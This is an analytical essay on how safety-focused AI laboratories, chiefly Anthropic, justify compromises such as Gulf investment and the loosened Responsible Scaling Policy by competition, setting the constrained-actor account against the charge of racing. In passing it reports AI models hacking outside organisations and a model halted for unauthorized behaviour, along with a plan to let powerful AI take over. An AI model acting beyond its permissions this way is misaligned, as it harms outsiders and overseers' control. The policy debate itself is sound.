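# Compromises that safety-focused AI laboratories justify by competition

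## What the competitive-necessity defence claims

In July 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although the money would "enrich dictators". "Without it, it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier," he wrote, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

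Safety-focused laboratories, such as Anthropic, are companies that give reducing AI risk as a main reason for building frontier models, which are those at or near the highest general capability available at the time. The label describes how a company presents itself. These laboratories have at times done things they once opposed, or loosened their own rules, and cited competition as the reason. The competitive-necessity defence is the claim that a laboratory had to do something it would rather avoid, because rivals do it and falling behind them would be worse for safety.

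### The three premises

For any compromise X, the defence runs like this:

1. Rivals do X, or will do it whatever this laboratory decides.
2. A laboratory that refrains from X loses capital, talent or influence.
3. That loss is worse for safety than doing X.

The argument needs all three. Amodei's sentence explicitly mentions only the loss of capital. The word "frontier" implies rivals, because a laboratory can keep improving its models and still fall behind if others improve faster. The claim about safety has to come from elsewhere in Anthropic's thinking.

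Rivals' conduct is the easiest part to check, because their releases, large investments and published policies are mostly public. But the premise also treats that conduct as fixed. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, a long-standing critic of the laboratories who posts as So8res (2026), paraphrases the defence as a claim that company leaders can't stop AI development but can pursue it more safely than their competitors. He says he isn't sure whether that is moral, but is confident that anyone who takes on the job must make an even greater effort to change the circumstances. If a laboratory could change its rivals' behaviour but doesn't try, the premise may excuse very little even if it is true.

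The loss comes in degrees. "Substantially harder" does not mean "impossible", and a laboratory that falls a few weeks behind loses less than one that can no longer afford to train large models. Small delays still matter in this industry. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei has said the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Whether the loss would be worse than X depends partly on its size.

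That comparison is the hardest of the three to settle. It concerns marginal risk, the danger a laboratory's systems add to what would exist without them, rather than absolute risk, the danger the systems pose in themselves. A laboratory can concede that its models are dangerous in absolute terms and still argue that building them left the world no worse off, or even safer. Nobody can observe what would have happened if it had held back, so the estimate rests on judgement, usually by people with a financial stake in the outcome.

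Amodei grants two points that weaken the premise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that being ahead lets a company pull others upward with more force but "also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that a company that isn't in the lead can still pull others upward, only less powerfully. So a laboratory that falls behind loses some of its good influence but also does less harm, and anyone making the defence has to weigh one against the other.

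### Why the laboratories say they exist

Losing ground is bad for safety only if the laboratory does something at the frontier that nobody else would do. The place to look for it is in the laboratories' own founding arguments.

Anthropic originally justified building large models mainly by the needs of safety research. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company argued that many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One example is Constitutional AI, which trains a model against a written set of principles. The company added that researchers need to see how such methods change with scale, and it expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of it. It also acknowledged that safety-motivated research might speed up the deployment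 of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

The same document gives an early example of such a decision. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude once the gap to the best publicly available models had narrowed, so both decisions depended on other developers' progress.

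Amodei's later account puts more weight on setting an example. He describes a "race to the top" in which rivals copy one another's good safety practices. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He denies that the phrase means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

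Written policy was supposed to work the same way. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic's post announcing the February 2026 rewrite, describes the original as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company should introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model passed a given capability threshold. Such a policy contains a pause commitment if it says the laboratory will stop training or deployment when its safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, which is its best evidence that other laboratories follow its example.

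OpenAI made a similar case for itself earlier, in its 2018 Charter. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also worried that the late stages of development might become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be that the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

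This promise nearly reverses the competitive-necessity defence. OpenAI was saying that losing the lead to a careful rival would be the safer outcome. Its essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause, and also held that stopping AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable. Euronews (2026) noted that the principles OpenAI issued in 2026 don't mention stepping aside. By then the company had also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connects that change with the company's restructuring into a for-profit business.

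Google DeepMind fits the label of safety-focused laboratory less well. It was founded in London in 2010 as DeepMind, and Google bought it in 2014. Its stated mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, which is a commitment about how to build AI and only loosely a safety reason for building it. Google also funds it, so an argument from scarce capital has less force there than at Anthropic. It is a useful comparison because its safety framework, like OpenAI's, came to include a rival-dependent clause, a provision under which a laboratory's requirements vary with what other developers do.

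### Two readings of the same conduct

On the constrained-actor account, a laboratory can't change its rivals' behaviour on its own, so it takes the least bad of the choices they leave open. Its compromises, on this view, are necessary to keep a careful developer at the frontier.

Critics who accuse safety-focused laboratories of racing say that they use their safety mission to excuse ordinary competition. This excuse never rules out a compromise, the critics argue, because some rival is always willing to go further.

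A single decision will rarely distinguish these two readings, because both predict that the laboratory will compromise and express regret. In his memo, Amodei wrote, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are," as The American Bazaar reports. A chief executive would write that whether he was reluctant or simply wanted the money and needed to keep his staff.

Asking whether the people involved are sincere does not help much either, because one can accuse a lab of racing without thinking that anyone is lying. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". In the same article, Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, agrees that Anthropic's employees are truly worried but thinks this makes matters worse, because if worried people build AI, then building it looks acceptable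 for anybody.

### Five questions that separate them

A series of decisions is more informative than a single one. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's conduct a "revealed strategy" of racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then using its lead to do alignment research. CA23 also grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. The two readings predict different conduct on five questions.

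A constrained laboratory compromises only when it has no workable alternative, whereas a racing one also compromises when it could have refused. Hindsight can mislead anyone judging whether the compromise was needed. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, but that doesn't show that anyone in July 2025 could have counted on the money.

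One test is whether the company made the smallest compromise that would solve the problem. If the problem is a single requirement that the company can't meet alone, the constrained-actor account predicts a narrow exception to that requirement, while the racing charge predicts that the company will take the opportunity to loosen more than the stated problem requires.

Whether a laboratory admits a compromise openly and in advance is evidence about its motive, because a company with a good reason has less cause to hide it. Advance warning also lets people object, but candour doesn't undo the damage to trust. Anthropic's Gulf plan reached the public through a leak, which Kurko (2025) covered on 24 July 2025 in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*. Anthropic itself announced version 3.0 of the RSP and gave reasons. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes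 the newsletter thezvi, thanked the company for saying in advance that it would not keep its earlier commitments, but still held that it had broken promises on which people relied.

If competitive pressure caused a compromise, the laboratory should reverse it when the pressure lifts. A racing company would keep the compromise and find another reason for it. This would be a very good test if pressure lifted more often, but rivals have mostly kept getting stronger, so a compromise that stays in place is usually weak evidence either way.

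The racing charge in its strict form is that the laboratory never refuses to do something when refusing would cost it commercially. Amodei disputes this, and in October 2026 he listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially, as Constantin (2026) reports in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*. One was keeping its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June. Another was the dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 over limits on the use of Anthropic's models. Fortune (2026) notes that many employees of its rival OpenAI had signed letters supporting Anthropic's position. A refusal counts against the charge, though, only if the cost was real and the company chose freely. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a later issue of thezvi, Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks that in several cases other legitimate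 considerations forced the decision. Amodei concedes in the same exchange that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision.

### Which decisions the defence covers

Companies also give reasons other than competition for controversial choices, and treating these as part of the competitive-necessity defence would make it look more common and weaker than it is. Amodei's list was a reply to nine criticisms of Anthropic by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei treated four of them, including compute deals worth $500 billion and a team designing custom chips, as ordinary business. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled three others better, including a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. He defended the remaining two, the rewritten RSP and a separate compliance framework, as necessary for flexibility.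 Amodei does not quite argue in any of these replies that rivals left the company no choice, though he does attribute much of what Calvin dislikes to the strategy of staying at the frontier.

A single decision can have both competitive and non-competitive grounds. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic cited the difficulty of telling whether a model has passed a threshold, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards too demanding for one company to put in place alone. The measurement problem would exist even if Anthropic had no competitors. OpenAI's early case for releasing models step by step didn't rely on competition either. The company argued that society adjusts better to a gradual transition than to a sudden one, and the five questions about competitive pressure don't test whether that is true.

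The main decisions, with the reasons the laboratories gave, are these:

| Date | Laboratory | Decision | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic | Keeps the first Claude for research | Avoid speeding up capabilities |
| By March 2023 | Anthropic | Begins releasing Claude | Gap to public models had narrowed |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Ties some safeguards to industry adoption | Limited value if others don't adopt them |
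| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allows looser safeguards if a rival lacks them | Rivals' conduct |
| July 2025 | Anthropic | Decides to seek Gulf investment | Capital needed to stay at the frontier |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Replaces its RSP with version 3.0 | Unclear thresholds, politics, limits of acting alone |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic | Holds its position against the Pentagon | Safety red lines |
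| February–June 2026 | Anthropic | Withholds Mythos-class models from general release | Cyber safeguards not ready |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | Omits the promise to step aside from its new principles | General need to adapt |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorized behaviour by the model |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Delays its next training run by at least six weeks | Higher safety and security standard |

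## The case that the laboratories are constrained actors

The fullest defences of these decisions come from people at Anthropic, who disagree about why the decisions were right. Amodei argues that a leading company can do good by setting an example. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, stresses competition from rivals, and told TIME that stopping would not help anyone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the RSP, thinks the main reason is that the old promises had design flaws.

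### What "race to the top" means

Anthropic hopes to raise its rivals' standards in other ways besides recruiting. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei adds that other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and that detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it works through many separate decisions, and he thinks people underestimate it for that reason. If the strategy works, the overall risk from AI should be lower than if Anthropic didn't exist.

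That standard is demanding because it includes Anthropic's effects on the rest of the industry. Even if the company's own models were perfectly safe, the strategy could still fail if Anthropic's success led several rivals to build faster and more carelessly.

The strategy has become more ambitious. In earlier interviews Amodei said that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or build models far bigger than other organisations' models, and that it could do its safety work on models reasonably close to the state of the art. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a "middle way" between not building AI at all and building it recklessly fast. Anthropic would show that a company can build carefully and also succeed commercially, so that AI companies start to compete on safety. The commercial success matters because if a careful company went bankrupt, its rivals would conclude that they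 couldn't afford to be careful.

Other companies may disagree with Anthropic about what counts as an improvement. In August 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia told Fortune (2025) that Amodei's calls for regulation amounted to "regulatory capture against open source" and were not a "race to the top". Nvidia had its own interests at stake, since Anthropic was also lobbying for controls on chip exports. Still, an example raises standards only if other companies agree that it is an improvement, or lose staff and customers by ignoring it.

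### Amodei's reply to Calvin

Amodei restated the strategy in October 2026, when Anthropic was under criticism over a leaked draft of its AI bill. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI wrote on 19 October that the company was still not engaging with the core objections to the bill. Two days later Amodei replied at length on X, in a post that Mowshowitz reprinted in thezvi. In it, Amodei thanked Calvin and said that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't get harsh criticism nearly every day.

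He spent much of the reply defending staying at the frontier. He wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is ...". On this view, compromises made to stay at the frontier are part of the safety strategy. He conceded some mistakes but claimed that Anthropic's commercially costly safety measures in the same year, such as holding back its Mythos-class models, "far outweigh" the items on Calvin's list.

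Most of the argument depends on the claim about the frontier. Amodei wrote that the strategy of setting an example works much better at the frontier, though Constantin summarises him as saying that it only works there. The weaker claim fits his November footnote about companies that aren't in the lead. If the strategy failed completely behind the frontier, almost any compromise needed to stay at the frontier would be justified, provided that the strategy itself was. If it is only less effective, each compromise has to be worth the extra influence it brings. Anthropic once made the stronger claim in public, saying that "you can't do safety from second place", but Amodei agreed that the company could have handled that comment better, so it seems fair to hold him to the weaker claim.

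Comparing the two lists supports less than Amodei wants it to. It is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices for safety, and a critic who counts only the compromises will get a skewed picture. But a company could make nine real sacrifices and still make a tenth decision purely for money. The items on the lists also can't be measured in a common unit. It isn't clear how many months of delayed release would make up for a given amount of spending on faster AI research, and Amodei doesn't try to estimate it.

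It is hard to judge how strong the pull on rivals is. Much of Amodei's evidence is the story about recruits who turn down other companies and tell them why. Mowshowitz likes the practice but worries about it a little in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, another issue of thezvi. He suggests that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever Anthropic is known for, which would give the other companies a false impression of how much it matters.

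A more public example is embedded evaluators, outside experts who get employee-like access to check a company's safety practices. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later advocated similar steps across the industry. The order of events fits his theory, but the rest of the industry had its own reasons to accept more scrutiny, because AI models from several companies had hacked outside organisations in a series of incidents that summer, according to KTVU.

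### Karnofsky's case against rigid promises

In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies and pitch it to companies. He now wants to loosen those policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for a rewrite of its policy the next month. He published his reasons when version 3.0 came out in February 2026, and said that the views were his own.

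He thinks safety advocates should seek the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain", though he says he doesn't value business goals for their own sake. He worries that a rule that burdens a company heavily and makes AI only slightly safer will harm the cause of safety. Such a rule takes up the time of the people who care most about risk, because they usually do the work it creates. Staff who find it unreasonable will try to satisfy its letter and ignore its purpose. It can also turn people against safety measures in general.

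A rigid promise makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if the company foresaw the situation correctly, but harder to do the right thing if it didn't. Karnofsky has come to think that companies fail to foresee the situation more often than he once expected, because AI and the politics around it change so fast.

Karnofsky gives one case where a firm target worked. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required its models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, when users sought help with chemical or biological weapons. Besides research, meeting this goal required engineers to build filters into the company's products, other staff to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and partners who offered the models elsewhere to run the same filters. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached the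 same level of protection without something very much like the RSP, but he remains unsure whether it was worth the effort.

Karnofsky thought the requirements for more capable models were too far out of reach to motivate anyone in the way the jailbreak target had. People generally took them to mean that Anthropic would have to protect its models from theft by state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without a pause in development, perhaps for years, or something that amounted to one.

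The promise also put pressure on Anthropic's measurements. If finding that a model had crossed a threshold would force the company to stop, everyone involved had a reason to find that it hadn't. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. This is probably his best argument, because it doesn't depend on what rivals do. But he is an insider with a stake in the outcome, and the same pressure could also be a reason to keep the promise and let outsiders do the measuring.

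### Why he thinks a lone pause would fail

Karnofsky doesn't expect one company's pause to alarm the world into action. He describes a large "grey zone" in which a company can't show that a model's risks are low but also can't convince others that they are high. Anthropic, for example, applied its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable effort that included a randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that halted in the grey zone would seem to be giving a false alarm, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He adds that a company has more credibility in proposing a draw when it is winning the race.

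Karnofsky also denies that the laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player would rather both hold back than both race, but does best by racing while the other holds back. If this described the industry, the way out would be an agreement to hold back, and a company that dropped its pledge first would be undermining it. Karnofsky argues that some companies not far behind the frontier, which he doesn't name, would treat a unilateral pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

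That answer is incomplete, because any player in a prisoner's dilemma would also take advantage of someone else's restraint. Karnofsky also needs to claim that these companies would rather race than join a pause that bound everybody. Their eagerness to overtake a company that stops doesn't show this, though it may well be true of some of them.

Amodei has since put more hope in coordination. The second step of the plan in his September essay is for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. This step makes sense only if enough companies would accept shared limits or governments can make them do so. Amodei and Karnofsky may disagree less than they seem to, since Karnofsky allowed in February that the situation could change.

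Karnofsky's defence depends less on competition than Kaplan's does. If every rival agreed to stop, Kaplan's stated reason for carrying on would disappear. Karnofsky grants that slowing down might then be right for Anthropic too, but he would still object to writing inflexible rules years in advance. So if competition eased and Anthropic kept its looser policy, that would count against Kaplan's defence much more than against Karnofsky's. Karnofsky also doesn't sound reluctant about the new policy. The political climate saddens him, but he says he is excited about the policy and wishes it had come sooner.

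### What the account asks of those who hold it

A laboratory that says competition leaves it no choice takes on some obligations. METR described several in 2023, when it proposed that policies allow a careful developer to continue if others were rushing ahead. The developer should first exhaust its other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It should then tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its work is no longer safe, and accept responsibility for continuing.

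Karnofsky would now soften that language, because he thinks it assumed clearer evidence of danger than tests can provide, but he still demands candour. Under version 3.0, if Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk system, it has to explain in a public report how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of its competitors and what it did to encourage regulation. Karnofsky expects such reports to be more honest once a bad finding no longer forces the company to halt. He may be right, but the same change means that the company no longer has to do much about a high risk it honestly reports.

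A company that justifies a compromise by competition has a duty to try to change the conditions it competes under. If only its rivals' behaviour makes the compromise necessary, a company that means what it says will work to change that behaviour, even where the result would bind the company too. Karnofsky accepts that society can't leave safety to the companies. In his November essay, Amodei proposes legislation with mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. These proposals would restrict Anthropic along with everyone else, as one would expect if it is a constrained actor. They don't show whether the company lobbies as hard for the details as for the principle.

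A constrained laboratory also has to refuse when refusing would help. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He has also changed his mind about when slowing down is useful. When others called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are much more informative, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His objection in 2023 was therefore that the time would have been wasted, and it had little to do with rivals.

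Karnofsky believes that even a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances. He has described them in a private document but won't commit Anthropic to them, because too much depends on the politics and the evidence at the time. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether those circumstances have already occurred, and can only judge the company by the times it does refuse.

### The objection that Anthropic chose its position

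Amodei and his co-founders chose to leave OpenAI and start another frontier laboratory. They could have worked on safety elsewhere or campaigned against the race. It seems odd for them to cite competitive pressures as a justification when they entered the competition voluntarily and those pressures were easy to foresee.

Amodei replies that staying out also has consequences. In the September essay he argues that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. Many organisations can build it, so in his view a careful person who stays out removes one careful participant without stopping the work.

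This is a reasonable answer to the complaint as it stands. A doctor who takes a job in a badly run prison has chosen to work there, but the prison's rules still constrain what she can do for her patients. If they are better off because she came, it would be strange to blame her for taking the job. But the doctor doesn't make the prison bigger, whereas Amodei admits that being ahead in AI accelerates the field.

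Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that its example encourages other companies to do both. He considers Anthropic's current "top" woefully inadequate, so he thinks the improvement in safety practices isn't worth the extra speed. He also uses Amodei's footnote against him, arguing that if a company can pull others upward from second place, or from a tie for first, it doesn't have to lead. Amodei can answer that a leader pulls much harder, but the evidence he gives in his reply to Calvin is that he has learned this repeatedly from experience.

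## The case that this is racing under another name

The charge that Anthropic is racing under another name is most persuasive when it grants that the company's leaders mean what they say. A laboratory decides whether to compromise by asking whether the world is better off with it at the frontier, and the people who decide this gain if the answer is yes. They answer yes, the laboratory advances, and its rivals cite the advance as their own reason to hurry. By the next decision the pressure has grown and the laboratory asks the same question again, so it never finds a reason to refuse, even if everyone involved is honest.

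The charge has four parts: the logic of staying in the race, the record of dropped promises, the interests of the people who judge the compromises, and the laboratory's own contribution to the competitive pressure it complains about.

### Pretext or conviction

Some critics go further and claim that the mission is a pretext. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Jack Clark of hiding a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Albergotti reported. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* makes a similar accusation about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Nearly every major AI company signed a July letter supporting a permissive policy towards these models. Anthropic declined, citing the risk of cyberattacks and bioweapons, and the article suggests that Anthropic's real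 aim is to control the technology. But a company that really feared bioweapons would also have declined, so the refusal is poor evidence of motive.

Some of the company's researchers clearly believe in the danger. Jacob Coxon, who did research at Anthropic and OpenAI for three years, resigned in September 2026 and said the two companies were "gambling with our lives". According to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, he denied that his fears were a marketing stunt. His resignation doesn't settle what the leadership believes, but it makes it hard to believe that everyone at the company is only pretending to be worried.

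The weaker version of the charge is that people at these laboratories are sincere but behave as racers would. Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively, and even to challenge the US government. On this view, sincerity makes the problem worse, because an executive who thinks his company's success protects everybody has a moral reason to want more of it, while one who only wants money may feel that there is a limit to what he can decently do for it.

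Sacks and The American Conservative object to the restrictions Anthropic asks for, whereas Coxon and Calvin want Anthropic to show more restraint. Expensive sacrifices for safety are a good answer to the first pair, because nobody gives up large sums to keep up a pretext they could maintain for less. They are a weaker answer to the second pair, whose criticism can hold even if Anthropic is sincere. But critics who accept that Anthropic is sincere risk making a charge that no evidence could count against. Thompson traces Anthropic's defiance of the government to the same belief as its commercial aggression, while Amodei lists that defiance among his costly refusals. To avoid treating compromises and refusals alike as confirmation, these critics should say in advance which refusals would change their minds.

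### No danger is high enough

The journalist Garrison Lovely has pressed the structural argument that once a laboratory believes the race is better with it taking part, no level of danger is a reason to leave. Suppose a laboratory puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it stays and 11% if it leaves. It should stay. If the estimates rise to 60% and 61%, it should still stay, even though it now thinks disaster is more likely than not, because only the gap between the two figures, the marginal risk, affects the decision. Greater danger may even widen the gap, because a careful developer seems more valuable when more can go wrong.

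Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. That condition would be hard to meet, because a laboratory could put the risk at 60% and still think that somebody might build it safely.

In CA23's account, Anthropic has a more definite stopping point. It would pause at the limit of what it thinks it can control and spend its lead on alignment research. It would then complete the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, and gamble on a "pivotal act", one decisive step that would secure the world against dangerous AI. The danger of losing control does prompt the pause in this plan, but CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead by then, so a pause that lasted only as long as the lead would be very short. CA23 still gives the strategy some credit as one of very few fully laid-out plans for lasting safety, and thinks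 it might be the best one if the risk of misalignment is negligible.

In late November 2026, critics accused Anthropic of "Handoverism", the intention to build very powerful AI and then let it take over. Mowshowitz replied in *AI #196* that "The Plan is No Plan", and suggested that if people can't avoid handing power to such systems, perhaps they shouldn't build them.

The best reply to the structural argument comes from the essayist Scott Alexander, who opposes what he calls SURA, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. Many of the futures that go well are therefore ones in which companies keep building AI and some of them take alignment seriously. Those futures become less likely if everyone who worries about AI leaves the companies.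 Someone who reasons this way wouldn't consider it a defect to leave the absolute level of danger out of the decision, because if leaving doesn't reduce a 10% risk, it doesn't reduce a 60% risk either.

Mowshowitz disagrees partly about the facts, since he thinks that people who quit the major laboratories and raise the alarm obviously achieve something. He also disagrees about ethics, because he considers it wrong in itself to build something that might kill everyone, and asks for a "damn good reason" to continue. A gain of one percentage point would be enough for someone who only compares outcomes, but probably not for Mowshowitz, and better forecasts wouldn't bring them closer to agreement.

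### Reassurances that replace one another

Ruben Bloom, who works on the discussion site LessWrong, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for more than two decades, object that whenever Anthropic drops one reassurance, another takes its place. Many people once understood that the company would not push the frontier. Later they could point to the pause commitment in the RSP. Since version 3.0 weakened that commitment, Anthropic has offered public risk reports, embedded evaluators and a call for the whole industry to slow down. According to AP, it also said recently that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

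Each of these was a fair reason to trust Anthropic when the company gave it. But Anthropic has since lost two of its main arguments for being at the frontier, and it still believes it should be there. This raises doubt about whether the belief ever depended on those arguments.

Karnofsky's case against rigid promises is the natural reply. Rules written too early need rewriting, and if a company's rivals keep getting stronger, the rewriting will often loosen them. A company that sincerely cared about safety but was constrained by competition would therefore abandon its reassurances in much the same way as one that was simply racing.

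The timing is some further evidence of racing. By Karnofsky's account, Anthropic loosened its old requirements when they might soon have forced it to pause. A company that was simply learning would sometimes revise rules that weren't about to constrain it. This isn't proof, because people often discover that a rule is unworkable only when they have to apply it. Still, outsiders should expect the current reassurances to be least reliable when keeping them would start to require sacrifices.

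### Who judges the necessity

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have raised the concern that the people deciding whether Anthropic has to stay at the frontier benefit if the answer is yes. Anthropic's staff hold equity, gain status from the company's importance, and can recruit colleagues more easily when they have a mission. The money at stake grew when Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the day *AI #195* (Mowshowitz 2026) was published.

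Even a small bias can reverse the decision. In the example with 10% and 11%, an error of just over one percentage point is enough, and no later result would expose it. So the weak version of the charge can be true of intelligent people who are trying to be honest.

Recruitment also reduces the number of independent judges. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes his nearly seven years at the grantmaking organisation, where he joined and later led a team investigating how much was at stake in advanced AI. He left to help design Claude's character. He showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, though he said he spoke only for himself. Karnofsky had gone to Anthropic earlier the same year. Two people who were unusually well placed to assess the company from outside now work for it, though both may have chosen well.

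People with a stake in the answer can still be right, and Anthropic's incentives are mixed. It hires many people because they worry about AI, so it risks losing them when it disappoints them. AP reports that two current employees publicly agreed with Coxon's post.

Outside review can correct part of the bias. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk report but affirmed that the risk was low. Such a review concerns absolute risk, and the company still relies mostly on its own judgement about whether the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier.

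### The rival that others cite

Laboratories that defend compromises by citing their rivals are cited by those rivals in turn. Coxon said that Anthropic and OpenAI were more focused on beating each other and global competitors than on safety. Mowshowitz noted that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index of capabilities and was three points behind on another. Each company could therefore truthfully describe the other as a close competitor.

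At times Anthropic has led its competitors. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei wrote that by withholding its Mythos-class models the company had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He offered this as evidence of restraint, and it is, but it also means Anthropic believed it was months ahead in February 2026, the month it loosened its scaling policy. A company that is ahead can still feel pressure from rivals who are catching up, but it has a weaker case than a company that is behind for saying that competition left it no choice. OpenAI and Google could also have cited Anthropic's lead as their own reason to hurry.

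Defenders of the constrained-actor account have a good answer to this objection. If several companies really are stuck in a race, each helps constrain the others, and all of them can describe the situation honestly. If Anthropic left, OpenAI, Google and several others would still be racing, along with Chinese developers whom the Trump administration is keen to beat.

This answer obliges the companies to try to agree on something better, because they are the ones constraining one another. The White House accord of September 2026 made that a little easier. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards, which Mowshowitz, in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, considers close to an antitrust waiver in practice. He acknowledges that it isn't a formal waiver and that the text doesn't mention slowing down, but the accord still makes fear of competition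 law a weaker excuse for not talking.

Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* holds Anthropic to a similar standard on regulation. It argues that transparency first and binding rules later, as Amodei proposes, is far too slow for the dangers he describes, and that the company has a responsibility to help create the political will it finds lacking. Amodei can point to his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which asked for government power to block model releases and is much closer to what his warnings seem to require.

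### Calvin's nine items

Nathan Calvin's October 2026 list contains material for all four strands. Mowshowitz sums up the question behind it as "what even is Anthropic?" The table lists every item, along with Mowshowitz's summary of Amodei's answer and the strand the item mainly concerns.

| Calvin's item | Amodei's answer | Strand |
|---|---|---|
| An in-house team designing custom chips | Ordinary business | Contribution |
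| Compute deals worth $500 billion | Ordinary business | Contribution |
| Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | Ordinary business | Contribution |
| Massive internal spending of compute to speed up AI research | Ordinary business | Contribution |
| Version 3.0 of the RSP, which gives up unilateral commitments to slow or stop | Needed for flexibility | Pattern |
| A weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal deployment | Needed for flexibility | Pattern |
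| A letter to Congress, later walked back, blaming Claude's hacking of outsiders on misconfiguration | Could have been handled better | Incentive |
| The comment that "you can't do safety from second place" | Could have been handled better | Structure |
| A draft federal bill that would override much state law and set a high bar for blocking a model | Could have been handled better | Incentive |

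None of these answers mentions a rival. Only the RSP rewrite had already been explicitly defended on competitive grounds, by Kaplan and in Anthropic's own announcement. The company gave a political explanation for the bill. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said some members of Congress were reluctant to pass a law that didn't constrain regulation at either the state or the federal level. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that circulating a bill shows what a company is asking for.

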